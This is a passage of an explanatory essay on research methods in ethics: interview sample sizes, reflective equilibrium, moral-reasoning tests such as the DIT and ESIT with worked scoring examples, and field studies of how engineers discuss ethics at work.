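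Researchers still try to set the number of interviews in advance. *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori* recounts a dispute that began in 2015, when Andrew Fugard and Henry Potts proposed a statistical calculation. In the simplest calculation of this kind, if a share p of a population holds some view, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With fourteen interviews, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%, for a view held by 10% of the population, and about 51% for a view held by 5%. The calculation assumes that interviewees are selected at random and that a person either has a theme or lacks it, and neither assumption holds for the trafficking study. *Q-Sat AI* (2025) uses machine learning to help researchers decide on saturation.

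In practice, researchers often mix the two positions. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of people publishing others' private information online in China, reports saturation after 14 interviews, confirmed by four more, but also reports using reflexive thematic analysis. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) does the same, with saturation after 12 interviews and three more to confirm it. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?*, counted the interviewees in 427 papers and found an average of about 17, with 13 to 24 the most common range. They have so far checked how 14 of those papers justified their number of interviewees, and many gave no explicit justification.

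Braun and Clarke suggest that researchers think instead about information power, a concept from Kirsti Malterud and colleagues. The more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. This suits the trafficking study, which claims variety but not saturation. But information power gives a sceptical reader no figure to check, and a researcher can always say that a small sample was rich in information. The fixed rules do make sense when the aim is to list the practical complaints of a fairly uniform group through identical questions. The evidence from Ghana suggests that a dozen interviews will find most of those complaints. When the aim is to learn how a profession shapes what its members can see, the number of interviews matters less than whether the researcher has spoken to people who see differently.

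### From what people think to what is right

Even if a much larger study found that nearly all investigators agree with E that finding victims justifies extensive linking of personal data, it would not show that they are right. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. On the usual reading of Hume, facts alone do not entail a moral conclusion, so an argument for one needs at least one moral premise.

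In the case of B's photographs, the team believed that photographs would put workers at risk and concluded that the tool should not collect them. That conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody should expose workers to such a risk merely to tell similar names apart. Most people would accept this premise, but no interview proves it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel take a similar step when they recommend lasting arrangements that bring survivors' knowledge into design. Their interviews show that such arrangements are rare, but the claim that they ought to exist also depends on a view about who deserves a say.

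Thick concepts such as "exploitative" seem to connect facts to moral judgments, since showing that work is exploitative appears to show that it is wrong. But people can then dispute whether the word applies, as with K's grey area between trafficking and smuggling.

Empirical ethics, which developed largely in medical ethics, combines research on what people do and think with argument about what they should do. Interviews can correct the factual premises of a moral argument, for example by revealing that a chatbot's user may have an abuser in the room. They can also show that a duty is impossible to fulfil under present conditions, as it was for D, and bring up considerations that a philosopher working alone would miss.

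Many who work this way use reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One starts with considered judgments about particular cases and general principles that might explain them. Where they conflict, one revises either the principle or the judgment until they fit. A principle for the trafficking field might be to collect any data that helps to find victims, but this conflicts with the judgment that B's team was right to refuse photographs. One could add the condition that the collection must not put the people in the data at serious risk. The new principle fits B's case, but it also forbids some of E's searches, since they may lead the police to people who sell sex by choice. Someone who thinks those searches are justified when a child is in danger must then change the condition again or give up that judgment. Interviews can provide judgments for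 this process from people who have faced such choices.

Critics, including the philosopher Richard Brandt, object that making judgments consistent does not make them true, because a set of prejudices can also be consistent. Defenders answer that every moral argument has to start from some judgments, and that the method allows any of them to be revised. The objection is especially strong when the judgments come from interviews. If Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right that institutions influence what people notice, then an equilibrium built only from investigators' judgments would have the same blind spots. Adding N and K would help, but none of the fourteen participants spoke as a survivor, even though the principle is supposed to balance survivors' privacy and safety.

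## Scoring the moral reasoning of engineering students

To be accredited by ABET, engineering programmes in the United States have to show that their students can recognise ethical and professional responsibilities and make informed judgments. A teacher cannot interview two hundred students for ninety minutes each, so many researchers in engineering education give students a written test of moral reasoning before and after a course and compare the scores. The tests they use most were derived from interviews.

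### From an interview to a multiple-choice test

In the 1950s the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began presenting boys with invented dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his dying wife, and the boy is asked whether Heinz should steal it. Kohlberg was interested mainly in the boys' reasons, and he concluded that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages, which he grouped into three levels. At the preconventional level (stages 1 and 2), people reason from punishment and self-interest. At the conventional level (stages 3 and 4), they reason from other people's approval and from law and social order. At the postconventional level (stages 5 and 6), they reason from principles, such as basic rights, that they can use to judge the law itself. One boy might say Heinz should steal the drug because he needs a wife to cook for him,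 and another because a life matters more than property. Kohlberg would place them at opposite ends of the scale, although they gave the same answer.

Classifying such answers takes trained people a long time. In 1974 the psychologist James Rest devised a paper version, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). Participants read a dilemma, rate how important each of twelve short considerations is, and then rank the four most important. Most of the considerations are fragments of arguments at one of Kohlberg's levels. Rest thought people would pick the fragments that fit how they already think. Some items sound lofty but mean nothing, and these help researchers identify participants who are trying to look sophisticated.

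Saving time was only one reason for developing the Defining Issues Test (DIT) as an alternative to interviews. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* disputes the assumption that interviews are the only reliable way to learn how people think about morality. It argues that people have little access to their own thought processes and that much of what guides a decision is tacit. Someone may recognise a good argument without being able to produce it. However, participants who take the test can choose only among considerations that its makers wrote.

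Two later tests use the format of the Defining Issues Test (DIT) with different stories. The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT), by Jason Borenstein and colleagues, has six technical dilemmas, including one about industrial lubricant leaking into groundwater. A team at Purdue University based the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument (EERI) on the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers. Researchers in medicine, business and education have used the DIT in hundreds of studies, and some have given it to AI language models.

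### Computing P and N2

All three tests yield two overall scores, P and N2. The P score is the share of a participant's ranking points that go to postconventional items. An item ranked most important earns 4 points, and the next three earn 3, 2 and 1. Each dilemma is therefore worth 10 points, and the six dilemmas of the ESIT are worth 60. Here is how an invented student might score:

| Dilemma | Ranks given to postconventional items | Points |
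|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and third | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | second | 3 |
| 3 | first and second | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 4 | fourth | 1 |
| 5 | second and third | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 6 | first, third and fourth | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |

The total is 29, so P is 29/60, or 48%. Studies that use the ESIT usually print this as 0.48.

P takes no account of where the other 31 points went. A student who gave them all to considerations of law and a student who gave them all to self-interest would have the same P. The N2 score is meant to tell these students apart by also using the ratings. Freeborn, Sweeney and Major (2026), in *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)*, give a formula that can be rearranged as

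N2 = P + 3 × (average postconventional rating − average preconventional rating) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of all those ratings together. Suppose our student rates postconventional items 3.8 out of 5 on average and preconventional items 2.8, with σ = 1.2. N2 is then 0.48 + 3 × 1.0/1.2 = 2.98. If the student had rated the preconventional items 3.4 with the same spread, N2 would be only 1.48. Since P can never add more than 1, the ratings largely determine N2 on the ESIT. The DIT and the EERI report N2 on a scale close to that of P, so an N2 of 58 on one test and 3 on another cannot be compared directly.

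In *Alchemy and Beyond*, Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) reanalysed old data to find a better index than P. They preferred indexes that responded to teaching, separated people of different ages and education, rose over time, and correlated with moral comprehension, prosocial behaviour and support for civil liberties. According to the Center, N2, which has since largely replaced P on the DIT, gave the strongest results in all but one of 27 comparisons, where it tied with P. This was a reasonable way to choose an index, but if researchers picked N2 partly because it rises with education, that rise cannot later count as fresh evidence for the theory.

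### The case for the test

The DIT still has far more evidence behind it than most measures of ethics. In large samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates, level of education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. The Center also cites a review of a dozen studies, with 755 students in all, in which scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last years of college. By convention, an effect size (a difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In another review, of more than 50 teaching experiments, courses built on discussing dilemmas raised scores by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. Scores were also significantly related to 37 of 47 measures of behaviour. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020) found that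 undergraduates' answers to the revised test, the DIT-2, form the pattern that the theory predicts.

Scores typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes, a link that is harder to interpret. Rest and colleagues counted a correlation with support for civil liberties in the test's favour, because people who reason from rights ought to care about them. A conservative critic could take the same correlation as a sign that the test rewards liberal opinions. The Center answers that the scores predict other outcomes even after researchers control for political attitudes. But it also reports that political scientists and philosophers had the highest P scores in the test's early years, and that Rest used them to anchor the top of the scale. The test may therefore partly measure how far someone reasons like a political philosopher.

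### Gilligan's objection

The psychologist Carol Gilligan objected to Kohlberg's scale itself in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had developed his theory on a sample of boys, and girls then scored lower on average. Gilligan suspected that the scale was at fault rather than the girls. She interviewed women, including 29 referred by pregnancy-counselling and abortion services, and heard moral reasoning about relationships, responsibility and who would be hurt. She called this an ethic of care, as distinct from Kohlberg's ethic of justice. It had its own development, from concern with one's own survival, through self-sacrifice, to taking responsibility for what a choice does to others and to oneself. A scorer who followed Kohlberg would tend to place talk of relationships at stage 3, below respect for the law.

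Later reviews by Lawrence Walker and by Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde did not support Gilligan's account of how women and men differ. The philosopher Christina Hoff Sommers complained that Gilligan had never produced the data, and Gilligan replied that leading journals had published the findings. The largest body of test scores also shows the opposite pattern to Kohlberg's early results. Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning development*, analysed 73,740 DIT-2 results from 2011 to 2020 and found that women had higher P and N2 scores than men at every education level and in every age group.

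These results are evidence against the claim that the scale puts women at a disadvantage, at least in its multiple-choice form, but they do not show that it covers all of moral reasoning. The DIT's "personal interest" category includes concern for maintaining good relationships as well as a person's own advantage. N2 falls when someone rates such items highly, so a participant who worries about a patient's family may lose points in the same way as one who worries about a bonus.

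Gilligan could find this gap because her participants answered in their own words, whereas people who rank twelve ready-made considerations cannot raise one that is missing from the list. But 29 interviews are too few to establish how women and men compare in general, and the 73,740 tests deserve much more weight on that question.

### Four years of engineering school

If moral reasoning grows as much in college as the older studies found, engineering students should score higher when they leave than when they arrive. Wagner, Burkey and colleagues (2024), in *The Challenges of Assessing In-the-Moment Ethical Decision-Making*, tested this at a public university in the northeastern United States. Their earlier research had found no significant change in EERI scores over a semester with substantial ethics content, but they thought four years might be long enough to show one. They compared 178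 students' scores from the spring of their first year (2020) with their scores from the spring of their fourth year (2023).

The average P score fell from 60.62 to 57.24, a small drop (effect size −0.18). If the true average had stayed the same, a change at least this large would occur in fewer than 2 in 100 such samples (p = 0.017). N2 rose from 57.49 to 58.08, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.65).

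Individual scores changed much more than the average did. The changes in P had a standard deviation of 18.71 and were roughly normally distributed, which implies that about 43% of the students scored higher in their fourth year. The average fall of 3.38 percentage points was also small, equal to about two points on the 60-point test. A student could lose that many by moving one postconventional item from first place to third in a single dilemma.

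Wagner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the students had matured. On this view, first-year students pick the noble consideration, while fourth-year students have encountered real projects and weigh practical complications. Since N2 held steady while P fell, they also infer that self-interested thinking had declined. If so, the points lost from P probably went to conventional considerations such as laws, codes and company procedures.

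Suppose a student faced with the groundwater leak used to rank the community's health first and now ranks the company's legal duty to report first. The student may have learned that a legal report is the quickest way to get a leak cleaned up, or may have learned to care about public health only when there is a law to enforce it. Most people would call the first change growth and the second decline, but both lower P by the same amount. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the scores leave them "in a position of conjecture". A rise in P would surely have been counted as success, so if a fall also shows maturity, as they read it, no change in P could count against the programme.

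The fall may also have more ordinary explanations. Both tests were compulsory homework, and final-year students may have put less thought into theirs, although the researchers discarded any test that took less than 1,000 seconds. The first test also came in the spring when the pandemic closed American campuses. The study had no comparison group of students outside engineering, who might have shown the same fall.

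Other studies of engineering students differ on the direction of change. The sociologist Erin Cech followed 326 students from 2003 until they graduated and found that their interest in public welfare declined. For *Exploring Perceptions of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Engineering Students and Professionals* (2022), Jesiek, Claussen and colleagues surveyed 226 students three times during their degrees and found modest improvements in how they handled situations calling for ethical knowledge and judgment. These students showed no increase in moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses for harmful conduct, and ranked health and safety as the most important consideration throughout.

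### Comparing the tests with students' own ideas

In *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making*, Cimino, Streiner and colleagues (2024) looked for convergence between measures by comparing students' DIT-2 and EERI scores with their concept maps of "ethical decision-making". To make a concept map, students write down the ideas they connect with a topic and draw lines between them. The researchers expected students with higher test scores to draw richer maps.

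Researchers scored the students' concept maps in two ways. The first was a formula that subtracted the number of cross-links (lines joining separate branches) from the number of concepts, then added 5 points for each level in the deepest branch and 10 for each cross-link. A map with five concepts, two levels and three cross-links earns (5 − 3) + 10 + 30 = 42. For the second, raters used a rubric to judge how comprehensive, well organised and correct each map was. Students knew many relevant terms, about 16 on average, but drew fewer than two cross-links between them.

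Total map scores had almost no relation to scores on either test. The rank correlations, which can run from −1 to 1, were between −0.18 and 0.10. The researchers conclude that knowing concepts and reasoning through a dilemma may draw on different skills. But only 54 students had both a map and a DIT-2 score, and 65 had a map and an EERI score, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. It also doesn't show which measure is at fault, if either is. The map scores come from a formula that gives ten points for a line, and they may not measure understanding any better than the tests do.

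The study also gives a reason for caution about the scores in Wagner's study. First-year students averaged 57.50 on the EERI and 36.62 on the DIT-2, although different students took each test. Typical DIT-2 scores are available for every level of college education, but nobody has collected enough EERI results to establish such norms, so a researcher can't tell whether 57 is high for a fourth-year engineer. Cimino and colleagues describe earlier work in which some first-year students reasoned more conventionally after ethics teaching, perhaps because they were meeting professional codes for the first time. A teacher who gets students to consult the code could therefore lower their P scores.

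### The engineering test in Shanghai and Alabama

The ESIT has shown clearer gains from teaching. In *The Relations between Ethical Reasoning and Moral Intuitions among Engineering Students*, Clancy (2021) gave it to students in Shanghai on the first and last days of a required course on global engineering ethics. Among the 71 who completed both tests and passed the checks for careless answers, N2 rose from 2.31 to 3.38 and P from 0.48 to 0.55. In the American study that validated the test, 319 students who took ethics classes rose from 2.97 to 3.41 on N2 but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on P. The Shanghai students began significantly lower on N2 and finished at about the same level as the Americans.

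In the American study, several classes improved more than a control group that had no ethics teaching. Clancy's study in Shanghai had no control group, so part of the rise in scores there may have come from students taking the same test twice. The rise may also reflect students learning which reasons their teachers value. Clancy doubts that the test's makers would class the Confucian principle "Show favor to those closest to me" as postconventional, even though someone may hold it after careful thought. A student who stops ranking such reasons highly gains points, whether or not they now reason better.

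Clancy also gave the students a questionnaire on moral intuitions. Those who cared more about care and fairness tended to have higher ESIT scores, which should give some reassurance to readers worried by Gilligan's objection. Students who had studied ethics before the course scored no higher at the start than those who had not. The ESIT's developers found the same in their sample, and noted that the effect of teaching may not last.

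Freeborn and colleagues offered 154 engineering faculty at the University of Alabama $30 to take the ESIT, and 38 returned usable answers. The 20 who taught ethics in their courses averaged 0.422 on P and 2.134 on N2, against 0.398 and 1.576 for the other 18. Neither difference was statistically significant. Freeborn and colleagues conclude that the groups did not differ, which is too strong, because with so few people a statistical test would more often miss than detect a real N2 difference of this size.

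Freeborn and colleagues found P scores for student groups ranging from 0.46 to 0.57, and the faculty's scores were lower than all of them. They suggest that the faculty had received less ethics training than students do now. When asked what they taught, the faculty mostly mentioned contracts, laws, standards and professional integrity. In the case of the leak, 24 of the 38 ranked a conventional consideration first, and 8 ranked a postconventional one first.

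These professors may think too little about the public, or people who know the rules on groundwater pollution may see the law as the practical way to protect the public. As with Wagner's students, we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Comparisons of N2 are even less secure. Freeborn and colleagues call 1.576 the lowest average of the groups they reviewed, but their list includes two student groups with averages near 0.58, which are either much lower or on another scale.

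### What students and engineers describe

Researchers can also ask people to supply the situations themselves. *How engineering students experience ethical situations* (2026), in the April issue of the *Journal of Engineering Education*, analysed interviews in which 30 final-year students described ethical situations they had faced as individuals, students or professionals. It used phenomenography, a method that maps the different ways people experience the same thing, and produced eight categories arranged on two axes. One axis runs from situations that concern an individual, through organisations, to society as a whole. The other shows how the student engaged with the ethical side of the situation.

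In the fullest accounts, students reflected on ethics and considered society, often after a realistic course project or an internship. This is more useful to someone planning a course than a three-point change in a score, because it suggests which experiences to provide. But the ranking of the accounts rests on the researchers' judgment, as the order of Kohlberg's stages rested on his. Interviews about the past also can't show whether the project caused the reflection, since a thoughtful student may get more out of a project.

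Jesiek and colleagues faced this problem because they had both surveys and interviews. They interviewed 33 of their students in the first and fourth years. By the fourth year, most students described ethical situations in more specific, engineering-based terms and were better at balancing competing values. They spoke more often of avoiding harm and doing good than of justice or respecting people's autonomy. Claussen et al. later suggested that teachers could use these four principles to help students weigh one value against another.

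In the interviews, students said internships and other work were especially important for learning professional ethics. In the surveys, though, students who had taken part in internships, ethics classes or service projects generally changed no more than those who had not. Jesiek and colleagues conclude that their surveys were probably too coarse to detect the change, and suspect that students choose activities that match the values they already hold. But the students may have overestimated what their internships taught them. The developers of the DIT would expect that, since they doubt that people can explain their own moral thinking.

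Interviews with working engineers suggest even more strongly that the workplace shapes how they think about ethics. *Applying Critical Incident Technique to Investigate Changes* (Kim, Hess and Fila, 2020), part of the health-products project described earlier, searched 25 interviews for events that had changed or confirmed an engineer's thinking about ethics. An event counted only if the engineer described it in detail and the researchers could identify both the way of thinking and the change in it. They found 81 incidents and sorted them into seven categories. The largest, with 34 incidents from 18 engineers, was immersion in a workplace culture. One manufacturing engineer described annual training, messages from the chief executive, and written procedures that everyone actually followed. Their repetition, rather than any single event, had changed his mind.

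An engineer called Iowa in the study wanted to line a section of sewer pipe with fibreglass because the acidity of its waste water was outside the permitted range. Her company chose a cheaper solution that met the required thresholds. Iowa did not consider this unethical, but it fell short of her own environmental values, and she came away with a clearer idea of how much the company would pay to do better. If she had taken the EERI before and after this experience, her P score might well have fallen. The interview shows that she had learned about cost without giving up her concern for the environment, which a lower score could not have shown. Readers may still disagree about whether it was good that she learned to accept the cheaper solution.

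The categories depend on judgment. One researcher drafted themes, and the other two each independently sorted half the incidents into them. These two agreed with the first on 44 incidents, put 21 elsewhere and could not place 16. The three then settled the differences by discussion. They expected the categories to change little once they had analysed the remaining interviews. The finished study, *Critical Incidents in Ways of Experiencing Ethical Engineering Practice* (Hess, Kim and Fila, 2023), reports 106 incidents from all 43 engineers in five categories. It no longer has separate categories for reflection and prior ethics training. Workplace culture remained the most prominent category.

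Only one of the 81 incidents involved a college ethics course. Such courses may still have had an effect, since the interviews were mainly about work, some of the engineers had left college decades before, and people may keep a habit of thought long after they have forgotten who taught it to them. To find out what the courses contributed, researchers would need to compare these engineers with similar ones who had never taken an ethics course.

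### Showing that a course works

A teacher who needs evidence for an accreditor can get some of it from a test. The DIT-2 has norms, and the ESIT has detected gains from courses like the teacher's own. The teacher also needs a comparison group, because scores may change for reasons unrelated to the course, and more students than most teachers have. In the DIT review, students who discussed dilemmas gained 0.31 standard deviations more than the comparison groups. By the usual calculation, a study needs about 160 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for each student's starting score. With 40 in each group, a teacher can conclude very little about the course from a result of "no significant change".

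The teacher should also decide before the course which change would count as success. If the aim is for students to apply the professional code, a lower P score may not be a bad sign, and the teacher should say so before seeing the results. If the aim is for students to question the code, the P score is a more relevant measure.

Interviews with a dozen students can show which parts of the course they used, what they misunderstood, and why their rankings changed. A teacher who finds that P has fallen could show students their old and new answers and ask for their reasons, which would help distinguish between the two explanations that Wagner and colleagues could not separate. Students may want to please the person who grades them, so someone else should conduct the interviews. Even so, a student's belief that the course helped is weak evidence that it did.

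Jesiek and colleagues point out that ABET's requirement contains at least three partly separate outcomes: recognising responsibilities, making informed judgments, and considering the effects of engineering on society. No validated test matches all of them. The DIT, the ESIT and the EERI are particularly unsuited to measuring whether students recognise responsibilities, because they present students with a dilemma that somebody has already identified. A teacher could instead give students an ordinary design brief that never mentions ethics, before and after the course. Two readers who do not know which responses came before the course and which came after could then count how many students raise a moral problem unprompted.

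## Watching for ethics in an engineering laboratory

In *Ethics as a rare bird*, Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019) looked for unprompted discussion of ethics in a working engineering laboratory. A teacher can do something similar by giving students a design brief that never mentions ethics, but the laboratory's problems came from real projects. The researchers call their paper "the story of a failed research project". Their observer never heard anyone discuss ethics, so the researchers had to find ways to start the conversation and then explain why it had not started by itself.

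### Three months of listening

The team planned to begin with ethnography to learn the laboratory's customs, then use cognitive ethnography, which closely analyzes recordings to study how a group thinks and decides together. They would try to improve how the engineers handled ethical decisions only after they understood real practice. They distrusted studies that put people in artificial settings. They defined ethics broadly, to include duties to society and the environment, and expected it to come up wherever values affected a decision.

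The laboratory, called the APR Lab in the study, had about 70 members working mainly on materials and mechanical engineering. It seemed a good place to listen because discussions often began by chance. One morning the professor in charge went for coffee and asked a student how the work was going. The student opened a file to show an interesting result, and people nearby got up to look and argue about what it meant.

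One researcher visited the laboratory every day for the first week and about once a week after that, and also attended scheduled meetings. She recorded 19 activities, from chance conversations to research seminars. Ethics was not a topic in any of them, even when a project raised obvious ethical questions. One team was developing an electric device that connects to the nervous system. Its members knew they would eventually have to test it on people, but they did not discuss that or what the device would cost patients, though they talked a great deal about how to teach doctors to understand it. When doctors and engineers presented an idea for gene editing, the audience asked many questions about the technology and its applications, but none about how people might abuse it.

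Lee and colleagues compare ethical discussion to a rare, shy bird that an observer may never see just by waiting. Waiting longer could have taken years and still failed, so they decided to prompt the engineers instead.

### Prompting the conversation

Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a method associated with Erik Fisher, places a social scientist or humanist in a laboratory, usually for about twelve weeks. The visitor regularly asks the researchers about their current work to help them notice choices and consequences they would otherwise miss. To disturb the laboratory as little as possible, Lee and colleagues asked each of 15 volunteers the four basic STIR questions only once: what they were working on, why, how else they could do it, and whom the work might affect.

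The volunteers described their projects in detail. When asked why they did the work, six cited a personal interest, four a professional aim and four a practical reason such as cost. Most gave no answer to the question about other ways of doing it, or said there were none. When asked who might be affected, they mentioned researchers, funders, companies and consumers. Only one said at first that the project would help people, but most said so once the interviewer steered them towards ethics.

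According to Lee and colleagues, only one interviewee raised ethics without being steered towards it. He was a business associate helping to set up a company, not an engineer, and he wanted a culture in which managers' decisions did not put engineers in an "uncomfortable situation". But the paper's summary of the answers includes another possible case. Interviewee 8 saw few alternatives "because of ethical limitation in implanting device in the body". Lee and colleagues do not explain why they did not count this answer. Perhaps they thought the interviewee was only citing a rule, not reflecting on it. But the rule had shaped the design, and they had set out to find that kind of influence.

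Their other method was a Toolbox discussion, a format designed to help researchers from different disciplines understand one another. Participants rate a set of statements and then discuss the results. Lee and colleagues added statements about engineers' responsibility and the social effects of design, surveyed the laboratory, and invited six of its best-connected members to talk for an hour. The six were four doctoral students, a research professor and a senior engineer. The facilitator told them how the laboratory had answered and asked what they thought, but gave no opinion.

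The six joined in readily. They argued that engineers cannot answer for the consequences of a project because they see only part of it. "They're not being told", one participant said. They therefore held managers responsible, since managers make the final decisions. They thought that an engineer who works for a company implicitly approves of its aims, so the main moral choice is whether to take the job.

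The survey may have encouraged some of this. Three of its six statements about responsibility began "Engineers are NOT responsible because", and one of those left it to the legal system, government, companies and professional bodies to check a product's effects. The statements also concerned engineers in general, and the participants answered largely about companies, although they worked in a university laboratory where they led projects. The discussion therefore shows more about how they thought responsibility works in industry than about what they would do if a colleague proposed a risky test of the neural device.

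Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both methods had a drawback. Once a researcher prompts people to talk about ethics, the researcher can no longer observe whether they would have raised it themselves. An engineer who says, after a hint, that a project will help patients may be reporting a long-held motive or coming up with one for the researcher. Lee and colleagues conclude that separating observation from intervention "seems unworkable" for this subject. They suggest action research, in which researchers openly try to change a practice while they study it.

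### Why nobody mentioned ethics

The engineers may not have cared about ethics. The six participants in the Toolbox discussion debated it as seriously as they debated technical problems, but they were among the laboratory's most influential members, they had accepted an invitation, and a facilitator was asking for their views. The hour-long discussion shows that they could talk about ethics, but it is only weak evidence that they cared about it the rest of the time.

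Perhaps the laboratory's members did discuss ethics, but only with people they trusted. The observer was a newcomer, and safety rules limited her access to two of the laboratory's spaces. But if privacy were the whole explanation, we might expect some of the 15 volunteers to have opened up in individual interviews, and one of them said they had never thought about the social implications of professional ethics. Still, the interviews are weak evidence of what the volunteers told their friends, because the interviewer was nearly a stranger to them.

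The engineers may have been under too much time pressure to think about distant social effects, as Lee and colleagues suggest for the neural-device team. That explanation doesn't fit well with the long, wandering discussions the observer heard, which included jokes and personal stories. The observer may also have had too little time to hear any talk of ethics. If one in ten activities included some, the chance of hearing none in 19 typical activities would be 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. If one in twenty did, the chance would be about 38%. Frequent discussion of ethics is therefore unlikely, but occasional discussion is possible. Such talk may also cluster at certain times, such as when a team applies for the ethics board approval that universities generally require for tests on people. The neural-device team may have been months away from applying.

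The remaining possibility is that the observer heard ethics and did not recognise it. Lee and colleagues defined ethics broadly, but in practice they listened for explicit discussion of harm, responsibility or social effects. They classified the talk about teaching doctors as collaboration between disciplines. Yet a surgeon who misunderstands an implant can injure a patient, so a team that works out how to explain its device is also protecting patients, whatever its reason for doing so. Lee and colleagues report that the engineers feared doctors' lack of understanding would hamper the collaboration, which supports their classification. Still, the result depends heavily on whether a concern must be explicitly described as ethical to count.

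Lee and colleagues think the engineers did not see their daily work as an occasion for ethics, because their training had never made discussing it a habit. They cite Erin Cech's research on students' declining interest in public welfare, which is consistent with this view. The explanation fits both the engineers' silence about ethics and their willingness to discuss it when asked. Testing it would require observing a similar laboratory whose members had been trained differently.

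### Robots, phones and design consultancies

Sorenson (2019), in *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics*, reports the same silence about ethics after five months among engineers in a Danish project to develop an industrial robotic cell, a workstation built around a robot. A robotics engineer said that ethics was "not relevant" in this field and mimed ticking a box. Others equated ethics with physical safety, which regulations already covered, or with job losses, which they thought automation prevented.

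Sorenson then told them stories, drawn from other engineers on the project and from professional literature, about how robots had affected workers. This worked much better than asking abstract questions. One engineer remembered a shipyard where workers had sabotaged a pipe-welding robot because it took over the difficult seams that earned them extra pay. Another had helped to automate the entry of numbers for bending sheet metal. Three years later the workers were still typing the numbers in by hand, because they felt this was the part of the job where their skill counted.

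Even then, the engineers did not accept responsibility. Software developers pointed to the system integrators, who pointed to the factory manager buying the robot, who pointed to the government. "Of course I would feel bad, but I wouldn't feel responsible", one integrator said. This strengthens the similar finding from the APR Lab, because Sorenson's engineers passed responsibility upwards without a survey offering them reasons to.

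Sorenson also watched decisions being made, which an interviewer cannot do. The engineers said that ethics belonged at the start of a project, when someone decides whether to build the robot. In practice, they made and remade decisions throughout the project. For example, they repeatedly discussed which lights should show operators what the cell was doing. Sorenson does not count this as ethical discussion, because the engineers talked about how the cell functioned and never about the effects on operators.

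Whether the engineers were practising ethics depends on the definition. One software engineer told Sorenson that the team considered safety "very deeply" and always changed a design that had a safety problem. The professional codes that Sorenson quotes require engineers to hold public safety "paramount", and by that standard the engineers were practising ethics all the time. Sorenson wanted to know whether they also considered operators' pride, pay and companionship at work, and by that standard they were not practising ethics.

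Katie Shilton's *Finding Values Levers* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from fieldwork in design laboratories. A values lever is a practice that opens a conversation about social values and encourages a team to adopt them as design criteria. In an invented example, a team tries out its own location-tracking app, and seeing a map of their own week gives the members a reason to ask who else can see it. Shilton spent three years as a participant observer at a research centre that was developing ways to collect data with mobile phones. Its members came to agree on values such as privacy, consent and forgetting, and translated them into technical features.

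The subject of the work may explain part of the difference, since people who collect data about other people's movements run into privacy sooner than people who develop materials. But Shilton was also trying to bring about the conversations she studied. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010) is subtitled "Interventions to Emphasize Values in Design", and in her account laboratory leaders and advocates help strengthen values levers. Lee and colleagues had put off intervening until they understood what the engineers did without it. Shilton's work is good evidence that the right activities and people can make ethics part of a laboratory's routine, but it doesn't show what her engineers would have discussed if she had not intervened.

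Dindler, Krogh and colleagues (2022), in *Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice*, found more ethical activity than the other studies discussed here. They interviewed 11 people at Danish consultancies that design digital products. One said, "Every single time we create changes, it is an ethical activity". The designers described refusing tobacco and weapons companies, hesitating over a betting firm, and taking a vegetarian colleague off a project. They said large questions, such as which clients to accept, came up at the beginning, and smaller ones arose as the product took shape. None of their workplaces had a formal procedure for ethics, and they relied on conversation and what one called "our own gut feeling".

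The interviewers had told the designers the topic beforehand and asked them to bring examples in which ethics had played a prominent role. Such a study can show what designers regard as ethical, but not how often ethics comes up or how far it affects what they make. Heriot-Watt University describes another difficulty, which arose in interviews about sustainability. When researchers asked product designers how their values influenced their decisions, many instead explained where the values came from, such as a childhood spent in nature. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk*, the journal article on this pattern, questions the assumption that researchers can identify people's values by asking about them.

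Dindler's study may nonetheless help explain the silence in the APR Lab. Several designers said they often settle ethical questions through the choices they make while working, without raising them with anyone. An observer listening for discussion would miss these decisions. Managers had also decided many of the largest questions before a project began, and an observer who arrived partway through would miss those too.

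The sites differ in ways that matter. Both sets of Danish interviews took place in a country known for flat workplaces, but the consultants could sometimes decline a client, whereas one of Sorenson's participants was mostly assigned projects and preferred not to imagine refusing one. People who have some say over what they work on have more reason to discuss whether it is right. But how the researchers asked and what they counted probably explain more of the contrast. The two studies that began by watching for explicit talk of ethics found almost none, and the one that asked for examples found plenty. A firm answer would require applying one definition and one method to all of these workplaces, which nobody has done.

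### Counting ethical turns in a design session

Another group of researchers gave up on natural settings and recorded designers working on tasks that invite unethical solutions. They adapted linkography, a method Gabriela Goldschmidt introduced in 1990. A researcher divides the transcript of a design session into small steps and draws a link wherever one step builds on another. The resulting diagram shows which ideas shaped the outcome.

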